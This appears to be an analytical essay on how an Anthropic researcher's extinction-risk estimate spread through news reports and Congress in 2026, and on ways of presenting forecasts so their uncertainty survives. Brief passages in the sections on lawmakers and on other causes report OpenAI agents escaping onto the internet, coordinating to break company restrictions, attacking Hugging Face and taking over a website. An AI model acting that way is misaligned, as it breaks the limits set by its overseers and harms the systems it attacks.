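Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than people does what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, then posted his own warning. Axios dates all three posts to the same night, while The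 Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) dates Hubinger's a day later.

| Speaker | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI kills everyone | by the end of the decade | none, only "could" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | the next decade | more than 10% |
| Marks | extinction "or similarly bad outcomes" | the next few years | none, only "could" |

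Hubinger endorsed Coxon's account of what people at the companies believe, but the probability and the ten-year period were Hubinger's own. Coxon used "decade" to mean the current decade, which had a little over three years left, while Hubinger used it to mean the ten years to September 2036.

Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported over 150 million a day later. One person can account for several views, so it had fewer readers than views. The post also doesn't contain the 10 percent figure, so most people who know the figure probably got it from a news report or someone else's post.

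### How reports changed the figure

Some news organisations quoted Hubinger accurately. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the number to him, included the ten-year timeframe, and didn't confuse his forecast with Coxon's date. The Chinese technology site IT之家 did the same in translation in *Anthropic研究员警告“AI灭绝人类”后，美议员呼吁政府拿出行动* (2026).

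Other reports changed the claim slightly. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* left out the ten-year period and combined two of Hubinger's sentences. Read literally, "could" makes the figure the chance that extinction is possible, not the chance that it happens. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* included the period, but its statement that Hubinger "has warned there is" such a chance makes a personal opinion sound like a finding. Its subheading compared the figure with the New York Jets' odds of reaching the playoffs, although football odds are based on many past seasons.

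A small AI news site published Chen (2026) under the headline *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. The headline changed "more than 10%" to "10%" and "within the next decade" to "by 2030", and it attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon. The article itself gives the correct person and period. Chen also wrote that Coxon's post had reached more than 100 million people, whereas other outlets had counted views.

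Changing the date makes the claim much stronger. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10 percent chance over ten years would mean a chance of

$$1 - 0.9^{3.3/10} \approx 3.4\%$$

by the end of 2029. A 10 percent chance by then would instead grow to about 27 percent over the full ten years. Hubinger may think that most of the danger comes early, which would bring the two versions closer together, but his post doesn't say.

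The same error appears in an article that attacks the number, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026). It quotes Hubinger's sentence exactly but a few lines later describes it as a greater than 10 percent chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". Shendruk thinks the figure is meaningless whatever its date, but her article still gave readers the wrong date. Critics of the claim about 47 percent of jobs had also spread a stronger version than the original.

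Some accounts reported the warning without the number. PBS reported that Coxon said some people working on AI thought it could "threaten human life" by the end of the decade, a milder claim than that it could kill everyone. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, mentions Hubinger's concern and the lack of a solution but not the probability he gave.

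### What lawmakers said and did

On 4 September, *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reported that politicians were focused on other things. A week later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described dozens of members, mostly Democrats, calling for urgent action.

Members of Congress made widely differing proposals. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wanted a select committee. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a bill he had already introduced with Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, that would require AI developers to build in a "kill switch". Moran called for prudence and wrote that "we need AI to flourish".

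The people who controlled the legislative timetable did little. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. President Trump said he was not concerned about AI causing extinction and worried more about losing the AI race. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously to Solender, thought Coxon was wrong and said people who bring extreme predictions to lawmakers usually damage their own credibility.

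None of the lawmakers whom Solender and Reuters quote mentioned 10 percent. They cited the warning or AI risk in general, while the number appeared in news reports and commentary.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office announced his bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* on 3 September, five days before Coxon's post. The announcement gives no probability of extinction, although Sanders had quoted Hinton's 10 to 20 percent in April. It describes how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet in July and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and it quotes promises by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to stop or pause if their technology became unsafe.

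Sanders and Casar's bill summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not include the 10 percent figure or any other percentage. The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also halt work on other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

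Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill on 23 September. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders argued that companies whose leaders admit to losing control shouldn't go further, and compared the possible damage to Chernobyl or a pandemic. Employees of AI companies also endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

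Sanders also held a private briefing for senators from both parties. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported the plan on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* said the speakers at the hour-long meeting on 16 September would be Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the July break-in. Hinton and Tegmark had both given percentages before, so somebody may well have mentioned one, but the meeting was closed to the public.

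Senators from both parties were also negotiating a narrower safety bill. Ashley Gold (2026) wrote on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that they might introduce it the following week. By 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) had published an article with a less promising headline, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*.

Cappelletti thought Sanders's ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Many Democrats had told Solender they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority, and in November they won both houses. As of September, their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had not decided whether to create the select committee. A ban would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

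### Other causes of the alarm

Hubinger's figure can't have caused Sanders to propose the ban, because the proposal came first. It could have influenced the briefing, but a day is little time to arrange three prominent speakers, and Sanders said the meeting would cover the "recent incident" as well as the dangers of AI in general.

The wider reaction is harder to explain. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had all given figures of 10 percent or more. Those figures had not alarmed Congress, so something other than the number must have changed.

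The July break-in, when OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, may have helped the warning spread. Just before Coxon resigned, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, which Irwin described as much harder to monitor than earlier models, and Reuters revealed the next day that OpenAI agents had also taken over a German website in May. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the break-in and AI's recent successes in mathematics had made people more receptive by September than they had been to earlier warnings.

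Publicity helped too. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Daniel Kokotajlo appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspects that Coxon also told advocacy groups in advance and asked them to spread the news, but he doesn't think anyone expected it to go so far.

Many Americans already disliked AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a poll that Cappelletti cites, 53 percent were extremely or very concerned about its effect on the environment, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Axios also mentions complaints about jobs, power bills and data centres. Politicians had reason to look responsive, with elections two months away and several governors thinking about running for president in 2028.

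These causes don't explain the timing. The break-in was two months old, and Congress was quiet on 4 September, partly because the Senate was in recess. The posts probably set off the reaction, and the incidents and public distrust made it much larger. Axios thought the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. But his short post contained a probability, a senior employee's endorsement and an admission that Anthropic had no plan, and the reaction doesn't show which mattered most. Lawmakers didn't mention the number, which suggests that the endorsement and the admission mattered more, at least in Congress.

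### A hunch and an honest answer

Shendruk called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". Like Narayanan and Kapoor, whom she quoted, she objected that it has no data behind it, and she added that averaging many baseless guesses gives another baseless guess. She also thought the debate distracted from present harms, such as the more than 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), Jake Gold, an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, objected that most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting extinction. He thought researchers should explain how things could go wrong and leave out the probability. But a warning without a probability can be as vague as Hinton's "not inconceivable".

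The Next Web agreed that a probability like this isn't a measurement, and stressed that it was Hubinger's personal view, not a company forecast. It considered the number newsworthy because the person responsible for the problem was willing to give it in public. Others ignored the distinction between his view and the company's, as Newport did in the title *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

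Both sides can be right, because an honest statement of someone's belief can still be a poor estimate of the risk. Lambert comes close to holding both views. He considers estimates of annihilation useless and thinks extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he also says that many employees of the leading companies, though perhaps not a majority, sincerely hold views like Coxon's. Marks claimed that more senior employees tend to be more worried, which an anonymous survey of the companies' staff could check. Hubinger's figure is not typical of experts in general, since the median AI expert in the 2022 persuasion tournament gave 3 percent for the whole period to 2100.

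Some critics suspected that the warnings were marketing, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good answer for him, but it doesn't cover Hubinger and Marks, who still worked at Anthropic. But telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future products would be unlikely to attract them.

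### Aircraft, and Gowers's attempt to reason it through

To explain why the public reacted so badly to the number, Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing that there was a one-in-ten chance the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't yet know how to make it safe. Axios added that almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

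This comparison is fairer than the one Harari, Harris and Raskin made in 2023, because it concerns aircraft that don't exist yet. But the argument works almost as well without the 10 percent figure. Aviation regulators expect a manufacturer to show that a plane is safe before it carries passengers, whether or not critics have estimated the chance of a crash. Casar made the same point without a probability when he complained that AI was less regulated than "the average food truck". The aircraft comparison is weaker when it comes to the harm from delay. Grounding one aircraft mostly hurts its maker, whereas a long pause in AI could delay the medical breakthroughs that Casar himself hopes for.

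In October the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) tried to think the question through from the beginning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* Another mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, had left mathematical research to work on AI safety right after winning a Fields Medal, and asked Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He admitted that he had avoided the subject, partly because he feared what he would have to do if he came to believe the danger was real.

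Gowers sorts the debate into layers. The first contains the objections that immediately occur to people, the second the standard replies, the third the replies to those, and so on. In January 2025, his main objection was that AI would need to want things before it could want to kill anyone. He now considers that a first-layer argument, and thinks that anyone who relies on a first-layer argument should at least know the reply. He wrote that he was "far too uncertain" to persuade readers of any particular position.

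He also described Tsimerman's case for getting mathematicians involved, which uses a probability in a different way from Hubinger. If their work lowered the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be

$$0.001 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} \approx 8 \text{ million}.$$

The result is the same whether the risk starts at 2 percent or 50 percent, so people who disagree about p(doom) can accept it. But if the work removed one-thousandth of a 10 percent risk, it would save only about 820,000 lives on average. Both calculations require an estimate of how much the mathematicians could achieve, and the evidence for that estimate is no better than the evidence for the risk itself.

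### Was 10 percent an anchor?

The best-known people who spoke after Hubinger did not settle on his figure of 10 percent. If it had worked like the anchors in laboratory experiments, people who heard it before forming their own view should have given estimates closer to it. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had given several percentages in 2023, now spoke of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term. Scholz thought catastrophe the most likely outcome, while Lambert put the chance of extinction close to zero. Gowers's example of a frightening estimate was 30 percent within five years, which he said was not extreme in some circles.

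This is only weak evidence against anchoring. Most of these people had thought about AI risk for years, and people who already have an estimate should change it least. Several gave no number, so nobody can tell whether they had moved toward 10 percent. A proper test would have required asking members of the public for a probability before and after 8 September, and showing some of them the posts without the figure.

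Anchoring on the 10 percent figure might not have made the public more worried. In AI Impacts' informal poll of 2024, the median participant put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 11 percent before reading any argument, so 10 percent would have been close to what many people already believed. Anchoring would raise the estimate of someone who started at 2 percent and lower that of someone who started at 50 percent, so estimates would move closer together but not necessarily rise on average. The alarm in September therefore looks more like surprise at who was giving the number than an effect of anchoring.

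Repetition is easier to tell apart from agreement in the news reports. Reuters, CBS, Tom's Hardware, Chen and Shendruk all printed a figure of about 10 percent, but they were all repeating Hubinger's estimate. Coxon and Marks agreed with Hubinger that AI could kill everyone, but neither endorsed his number. Another person's estimate of 10 percent would count as agreement if they had recorded it before 8 September, or if they gave their own reasons and time period.

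Hinton's, Musk's and Amodei's figures predate Hubinger's, but they cover different events and weren't all independent of each other. Hubinger's figure may not be independent either. Toby Ord had published his estimate of 1 in 10 six years earlier, and people who work on AI safety have been hearing similar numbers ever since. Hubinger's post includes no calculation, so readers can't tell whether he reached 10 percent on his own or started from a familiar number.

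## Ways of presenting forecasts so that the range survives, 1996 to 2026

Some headlines left out even the words "more than" from Hubinger's "more than 10%". Central banks, climate scientists and weather forecasters have spent decades looking for ways to publish a forecast so that people repeat its uncertainty too. Researchers have tested several of these methods, though rarely on policymakers.

### The Bank of England's fan chart

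The Bank of England has published its inflation forecast as a fan chart since February 1996. The chart shows past inflation as a line and the forecast as coloured bands that get wider further into the future. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), a review the Bank commissioned from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, describes how the Bank draws the bands.

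The centre of the fan is the mode, the path that the Bank's interest-rate committee thinks most likely. The width is based on the Bank's forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on 2020. The actual figure should fall in the narrowest band about 30 percent of the time and somewhere in the fan 90 percent of the time. If past errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and the most likely figure is 2 percent, the narrowest band runs from about 1.6 to 2.4 percent and the whole fan from about 0.4 to 3.6 percent.

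The committee could also widen the fan, or make it lopsided if it thought inflation was more likely to be above the central path than below it. Bernanke found little data or analysis behind these adjustments and thought they gave a false sense of precision. Most of the journalists and financial market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts, which rarely appeared in news reports. He recommended that the Bank drop them and instead publish its record of past errors, a discussion of the risks, and alternative scenarios.

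An experiment published two years later supports keeping the charts. McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh*, showed inflation forecasts for invented economies to 300 members of the British public and 75 experts. When a forecast was a single line with no range, half of the public participants thought it showed little uncertainty, and the other half correctly said they couldn't tell. About 50 percent of the public participants could work out a probability from a fan chart, as could about 80 percent of the experts. Among the public participants, 42 percent could do so from a box plot or a speedometer-style dial, and 17 percent from a plain range, which gave them less to work with because it marked only the 99 percent limits.

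Many people misread dot plots of nine forecasters' best guesses. The dots show how much the forecasters disagree, but people took them to mean that the outcome was fairly certain. This matters for AI because news reports often put a few forecasters' dates side by side. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. A reader could easily conclude that automated coding would arrive between those dates, although each forecaster gave a 50 percent chance that it would arrive after his own median.

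In a second experiment, people forecast inflation themselves, saw a central bank's forecast as either a line or a fan, and revised their answers. They then learned that the bank had been wrong about the first year, and revised again. At first the line was slightly more persuasive, and people who saw it gave final-year forecasts 0.03 percentage points closer to the bank's than people who saw the fan. But after a large miss that pushed inflation up and away from the bank's longer-term forecast, people who had seen the fan stayed about 0.25 points closer to that forecast than those who had seen the line. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the bank issued a new forecast. McMahon and colleagues describe the sample both as 1,600 participants and as 1,600 observations. Each person took part twice, so there may have been only about 800 people.

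The fan chart did less to reduce overconfidence. When the researchers asked people for limits that would almost certainly contain the true inflation figure, most gave a range narrower than the one that had contained the middle half of past figures. A fan covering 90 percent of outcomes widened people's ranges by about a tenth of the width of that historical range, and one covering 70 percent had little effect.

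The Bank has kept its fan charts but simplified them. In *Monetary policymaking at the Bank of England in uncertain times*, Dhami, Goldby and colleagues (2025) announced that the Bank would base the charts on past forecast errors alone "for now" and describe the balance of risks in words. Millard (2026), who studied the fan charts of NIESR, another British forecaster, also thought past errors were a useful guide to a fan's width but saw no convincing way to decide how lopsided it should be.

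### Scenarios in place of a central forecast

A fan chart also can't show that the assumption behind a forecast is unlikely. The Bank's forecasts assume that the government will do only what it has announced. In February 2021 the Bank therefore assumed that the furlough scheme, which paid workers' wages during the pandemic, was about to end, and it projected high unemployment. Most people expected the government to extend the scheme. In August 2022 the Bank forecast a long recession on the assumption that the government wouldn't help households with their energy bills. Bernanke wanted scenarios partly because they would let the Bank state different assumptions and show what follows from each.

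Scenarios can also show that the future may go one of two ways. *Evolving approaches to monetary policy communication in the face of uncertainty* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements survey of 25 central banks, gives the example of 2020, when nobody knew whether a Covid vaccine would arrive in time. A fan chart centred on the average of "vaccine" and "no vaccine" would have described neither outcome. About 45 percent of the banks published scenarios in 2025, up from about 25 percent before the pandemic, but almost three-quarters still published fan charts.

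In April 2026 the Bank of England went further and published no central forecast, because of the war in Iran. It published three scenarios instead, A, B and C, ordered from the least inflationary to the most (Reuters, 2026). In *Central reservations* (2026), Alan Taylor, a member of the interest-rate committee, later calculated the forecast that the Bank would normally have published, which lay between A and B. Anyone who took B for the Bank's best guess would have expected more inflation than that forecast implied. Scenario C assumed energy prices so high that traders put the chance of even higher prices at only about 5 percent.

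Taylor thinks people need to know which outcome is most likely, and that if a central bank doesn't tell them, somebody else will. He also defended the fan chart, since removing it doesn't remove the uncertainty. Publishing rough probabilities with the scenarios, as he suggested, would solve much of the problem. It would also help with AI, where one detailed scenario with 2027 in its title became better known than its authors' median forecasts.

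### "Very likely" and its number

The IPCC mostly expresses probability in words from a fixed list, in which "very likely" means a chance of at least 90 percent, "likely" at least 66, "unlikely" at most 33 and "very unlikely" at most 10. It uses a separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, for the amount of evidence and the level of agreement among experts. Jessica O'Reilly traces the system's history in *Part IV*, a group of chapters on the IPCC's procedures introduced by De Pryck and Hulme (2022). In 1990 only the physical scientists used such language. The IPCC first tried to standardise it for the 2001 report and extended it to all three working groups for the 2007 report.

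Readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability terms as it intends. In 2009 David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were too close to 50 percent, so they took "very likely" to mean well below 90 percent and "very unlikely" to mean well above 10 percent. Giving them the IPCC's table of definitions helped little. Printing the number in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought answers closer to the official meaning. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues reported the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages.

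The practical advice is to put the number next to the likelihood term, because readers won't look it up in a separate table. The same probably applies to other parts of a forecast, since a definition of AGI in a footnote is about as easy to miss as that table.

A fixed vocabulary can also become a bargaining tool. When governments met in 2021 to approve the IPCC's summary sentence by sentence, Saudi Arabia's delegates objected to the word "dominant" because it wasn't on the list, and repeatedly questioned statements that had no number. O'Reilly thinks this was partly a way to slow the meeting. German delegates replied several times that statements of fact don't need a likelihood term.

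The IPCC's likelihood terms would suit extinction forecasts badly. Hubinger's "more than 10%" would probably count as "unlikely", and a 10 percent chance of extinction could even be called "very unlikely". Both labels would be correct, but they would reassure people about a risk they would never accept from an aircraft. The IPCC has also had trouble with unlikely disasters. Its 2007 report left rapid ice-sheet flow out of its assessment, though it acknowledged the omission. The guidance for the next report told authors to cover the extreme ends of the range.

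### Numerical ranges and the hurricane cone

In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces public trust, as officials often fear. In five experiments on 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website, some participants read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration by itself, while others read it with a numerical range or a verbal statement that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. This is good evidence for expressing uncertainty as a numerical range. But the experiments used existing measurements rather than forecasts, and a range of 20 years for AGI may look more like ignorance than a small margin of error does.

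Ranges can help people make decisions. In 2012 Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc had students decide whether to salt roads using temperature forecasts. Those who also saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more. But in a 2013 study by Sonia Savelli and Joslyn, about a third of the people who saw a range drawn on a temperature forecast thought it showed how the temperature would vary during the day. "AGI between 2027 and 2035" could be misread in a similar way, as saying that AGI will arrive gradually over eight years.

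The best-known range in weather forecasting is the cone that the US National Hurricane Center draws around a storm's predicted path. The storm's centre stays inside the cone about two-thirds of the time. In August 2004 Hurricane Charley hit the Florida coast inside the cone but well south of its centre line. Kenneth Broad and colleagues studied that hurricane season and found that many people had looked mainly at the line. People can therefore overlook a range even when it is printed right beside the central estimate.

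Removing the line creates a different problem. In experiments by Ian Ruginski, Lace Padilla and colleagues, students who saw a cone tended to think the storm would grow, because the cone widens. Students who saw a bundle of possible paths made this mistake less often, but they expected more damage at a place if one of the paths crossed it, even though the paths were only samples. *AI 2027* may have had the same effect on its readers, because it describes one detailed path that runs through a particular year.

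### Tests on policymakers

Most of this evidence comes from students, online volunteers or the general public. McMahon and colleagues personally recruited the experts in their first experiment, who included doctoral students as well as central bank staff and financial journalists. Only members of the public took part in the second experiment, so it didn't test how experts react when a forecast goes wrong.

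At the 2015 climate conference in Paris, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked negotiators how much the world would warm by 2100, showed them a summary of climate models' forecasts in one of three formats, and asked again. The negotiators gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier opinions, but they moved closer to the forecasts when the summary showed each model's result as well as the overall range. Business students who took the same test moved closer to the forecasts than the negotiators did, and the format made no difference to them. Tests on students may therefore not show which formats help officials.

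### Curves, sliders and dates for AGI

No comparable experiment appears to have tested how policymakers respond to different ways of displaying AI forecasts. The formats in use are adapted from those above, but AGI forecasters have no record of past errors from which to set the width of a range. They therefore have to set it by judgement, which was the part of the fan chart that Bernanke trusted least.

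On the forecasting site Metaculus, users draw a probability curve over the possible dates. The site scores the whole curve, so a user who makes it too narrow risks a very bad score. The curve contains far more information than a single date, but a journalist can't put it in a sentence and can easily quote the median, which the site also displays.

The AI Futures Project lets readers edit the inputs to its forecast and see how the dates shift. *AI Futures Model* (2026), an unsigned summary of the project's model, notes that many of these inputs are judgement calls. Editing them is a good way to learn which assumptions matter, but most visitors probably leave the settings alone, so whoever chooses the defaults determines the headline number.

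Sliders also can't show that the model itself may be wrong. The first version used the length of tasks that AI could complete to estimate when AI would automate coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group called this method's weaknesses "huge", because it was unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any would be. It added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and one based on AI companies' revenue. Printing the results of several methods side by side shows readers more of the uncertainty than one model with adjustable settings.

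Another option is to give probabilities for several dates, as Karnofsky did in 2021 when he estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2036, 2060 and 2100. When the AI Futures Project reconstructed Lifland's past forecasts, it quoted all three figures as roughly Lifland's view in 2021. But its graph shows only medians, so his 2021 view appears there as the single year 2060.

Some people who work on AI risk prefer to talk about "broad timelines". They would tell a minister that AGI could arrive before 2030 and will probably arrive before 2040, and that a sensible plan has to work in either case. This avoids the loss of credibility when a widely quoted forecast year passes without AGI. It also encourages governments to fund slow projects, such as training more researchers, as well as emergency measures.

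This approach is weak because "could" can mean a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance, which call for different policies. A range can also be too broad. If new evidence favours 2027, a forecaster who keeps saying "some time in the next 15 years" is withholding information a government needs. Broad timelines work better with a probability for each date.

### What the AI Futures Project changed

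The paragraph that the AI Futures Project added to the foreword of *AI 2027* in November 2025 did not stop newspapers from misreporting the group's dates less than two months later. Few journalists writing about a new forecast are likely to reread the foreword of an old one.

The group's later changes, including the new default settings on the model's website, altered what readers see first. In its reply to the newspapers, the AI Futures Project showed Kokotajlo's whole distribution near the top. A table further down made the distinctions the newspapers had missed. It separated the most likely year, the median, and the date the model gives when every input is set to its median, and it separated the model's results from each forecaster's own beliefs.

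The graph of medians since 2018 shows how often the two forecasters have changed their minds, which is a reason not to treat the latest date as settled. But it has no bands around the lines, and half of the members of the public in McMahon and colleagues' experiment took a line without bands to mean there was little uncertainty.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project opened a forecast update with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" and said it was tentatively planning to update its forecasts every quarter. Regular updates may make each new date less newsworthy, as Hine hoped weekly estimates would during a pandemic.

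News coverage of the November 2026 update was more careful than January's in some ways. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, kept the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. It gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's estimate that test scores at Anthropic were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and explained that METR's figure of 80 percent for AI's share of the acceleration was a guess. Its headline said that a superhuman AI researcher "may" come next year, and Defense One's said much the same about superintelligence. Neither headline included the group's 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

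That range would have needed an explanation anyway. Lifland and colleagues introduce it with "We also predict", which could mean that the most sceptical of them said 35 percent and the least sceptical 65, or that they all considered anything in between reasonable. A reader could also mistake it for a margin of error like an opinion poll's.

### The example forecast, rewritten

The invented forecaster from the start of 2025 thought AGI most likely to arrive in 2027 and had a median of 2029, provided nobody slowed development down. A journalist who shortened that would probably keep one of the two years and lose the condition. The forecaster could write this instead:

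> The forecaster sees a 25 percent chance that AI will match people at nearly all mental work by the end of 2027, but thinks it will probably take longer. The forecaster puts the chance at 73 percent by the end of 2035, and sees a 10 percent chance that AI still won't have reached that level by the end of 2050.

| By the end of | Overall chance | If nobody slows development | If governments or companies slow it |
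|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 2030 | 51% | 58% | 30% |
| 2035 | 73% | 78% | 58% |
| 2050 | 90% | 92% | 84% |

The third column comes from the original forecast. The last column needs three new assumptions, for 2030, 2035 and 2050. The overall chance gives the third column a weight of 75 percent and the last a weight of 25, as before. For 2030 that is

$$0.75 \times 58\% + 0.25 \times 30\% = 51\%.$$

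A journalist can drop either sentence, or stop at either comma, and the rest will still be true. The same is true if they drop any row of the table or the last two columns. Every date has a probability attached, and the overall chance already allows for a slowdown, so it stays true if the condition is cut. The forecaster is the subject of both sentences because an attribution like "according to one forecaster" is easy to delete.

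The last two columns matter most to a legislature because they show that this forecaster thinks a slowdown would cut the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 from 30 to 10 percent, which the overall figure does not show. Nobody has tested whether this format is more likely than a median to be repeated intact, and an editor could still put the headline "AGI by 2027" above it.

### One number to plan with

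Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, doubts that better displays are enough, because institutions reward false certainty. Since 2011 he has argued that researchers get more attention for strong findings than for hedged ones, and that the public and officials prefer advisers who give a clear answer. These incentives tempt analysts to make assumptions they can't defend. He calls the result "incredible certitude", meaning certainty that isn't credible.

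One of Manski's main examples is the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what American laws will cost. In March 2010 it predicted that President Obama's health care reform would reduce the federal deficit by $138 billion over ten years. It gave no range, although the figure depended on how millions of people, employers and insurers would react to a law that hadn't passed yet. Manski wants the office to publish ranges. He also retells a story about President Lyndon Johnson, who supposedly told an economist that ranges were for cattle and asked for a number.

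Johnson had a point, because a budget has to contain one figure for inflation and a hospital has to order a definite number of beds. He also has some experimental support. Rholes and Petersen (2020), in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections*, ran a laboratory economy in which participants' own expectations affected inflation. Precise forecasts from the central bank guided those expectations better and reduced disagreement. This helps a central bank, whose forecast is more likely to come true if people believe it, but a forecaster of AGI has much less reason to want everyone to agree on a date.

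Officials can also get their one number from a range. Suppose a government has to choose a date $d$ by which its safety rules will be ready. Each year that the rules come after AGI costs $a$, and each year that they are ready too early costs $b$. If $F(d)$ is the chance that AGI arrives by $d$, and "never" counts as some fixed distant year, the average cost is lowest when

$$F(d) = \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

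If being a year late does three times as much harm as being a year early, the right-hand side is 1/4. In the table, the overall chance of AGI reaches 25 percent at the end of 2027, so the government should have its rules ready by then, even though AGI will probably come later. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, it should choose the median, which falls in 2030. The forecaster can't make this choice for the government, because only the government can weigh the harms.

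The government would still have to label the date as a deadline for its own preparations. If it writes only "AGI by 2027" in its strategy, people will read the date as a forecast, as they did with the figure of 65,000 deaths from swine flu.
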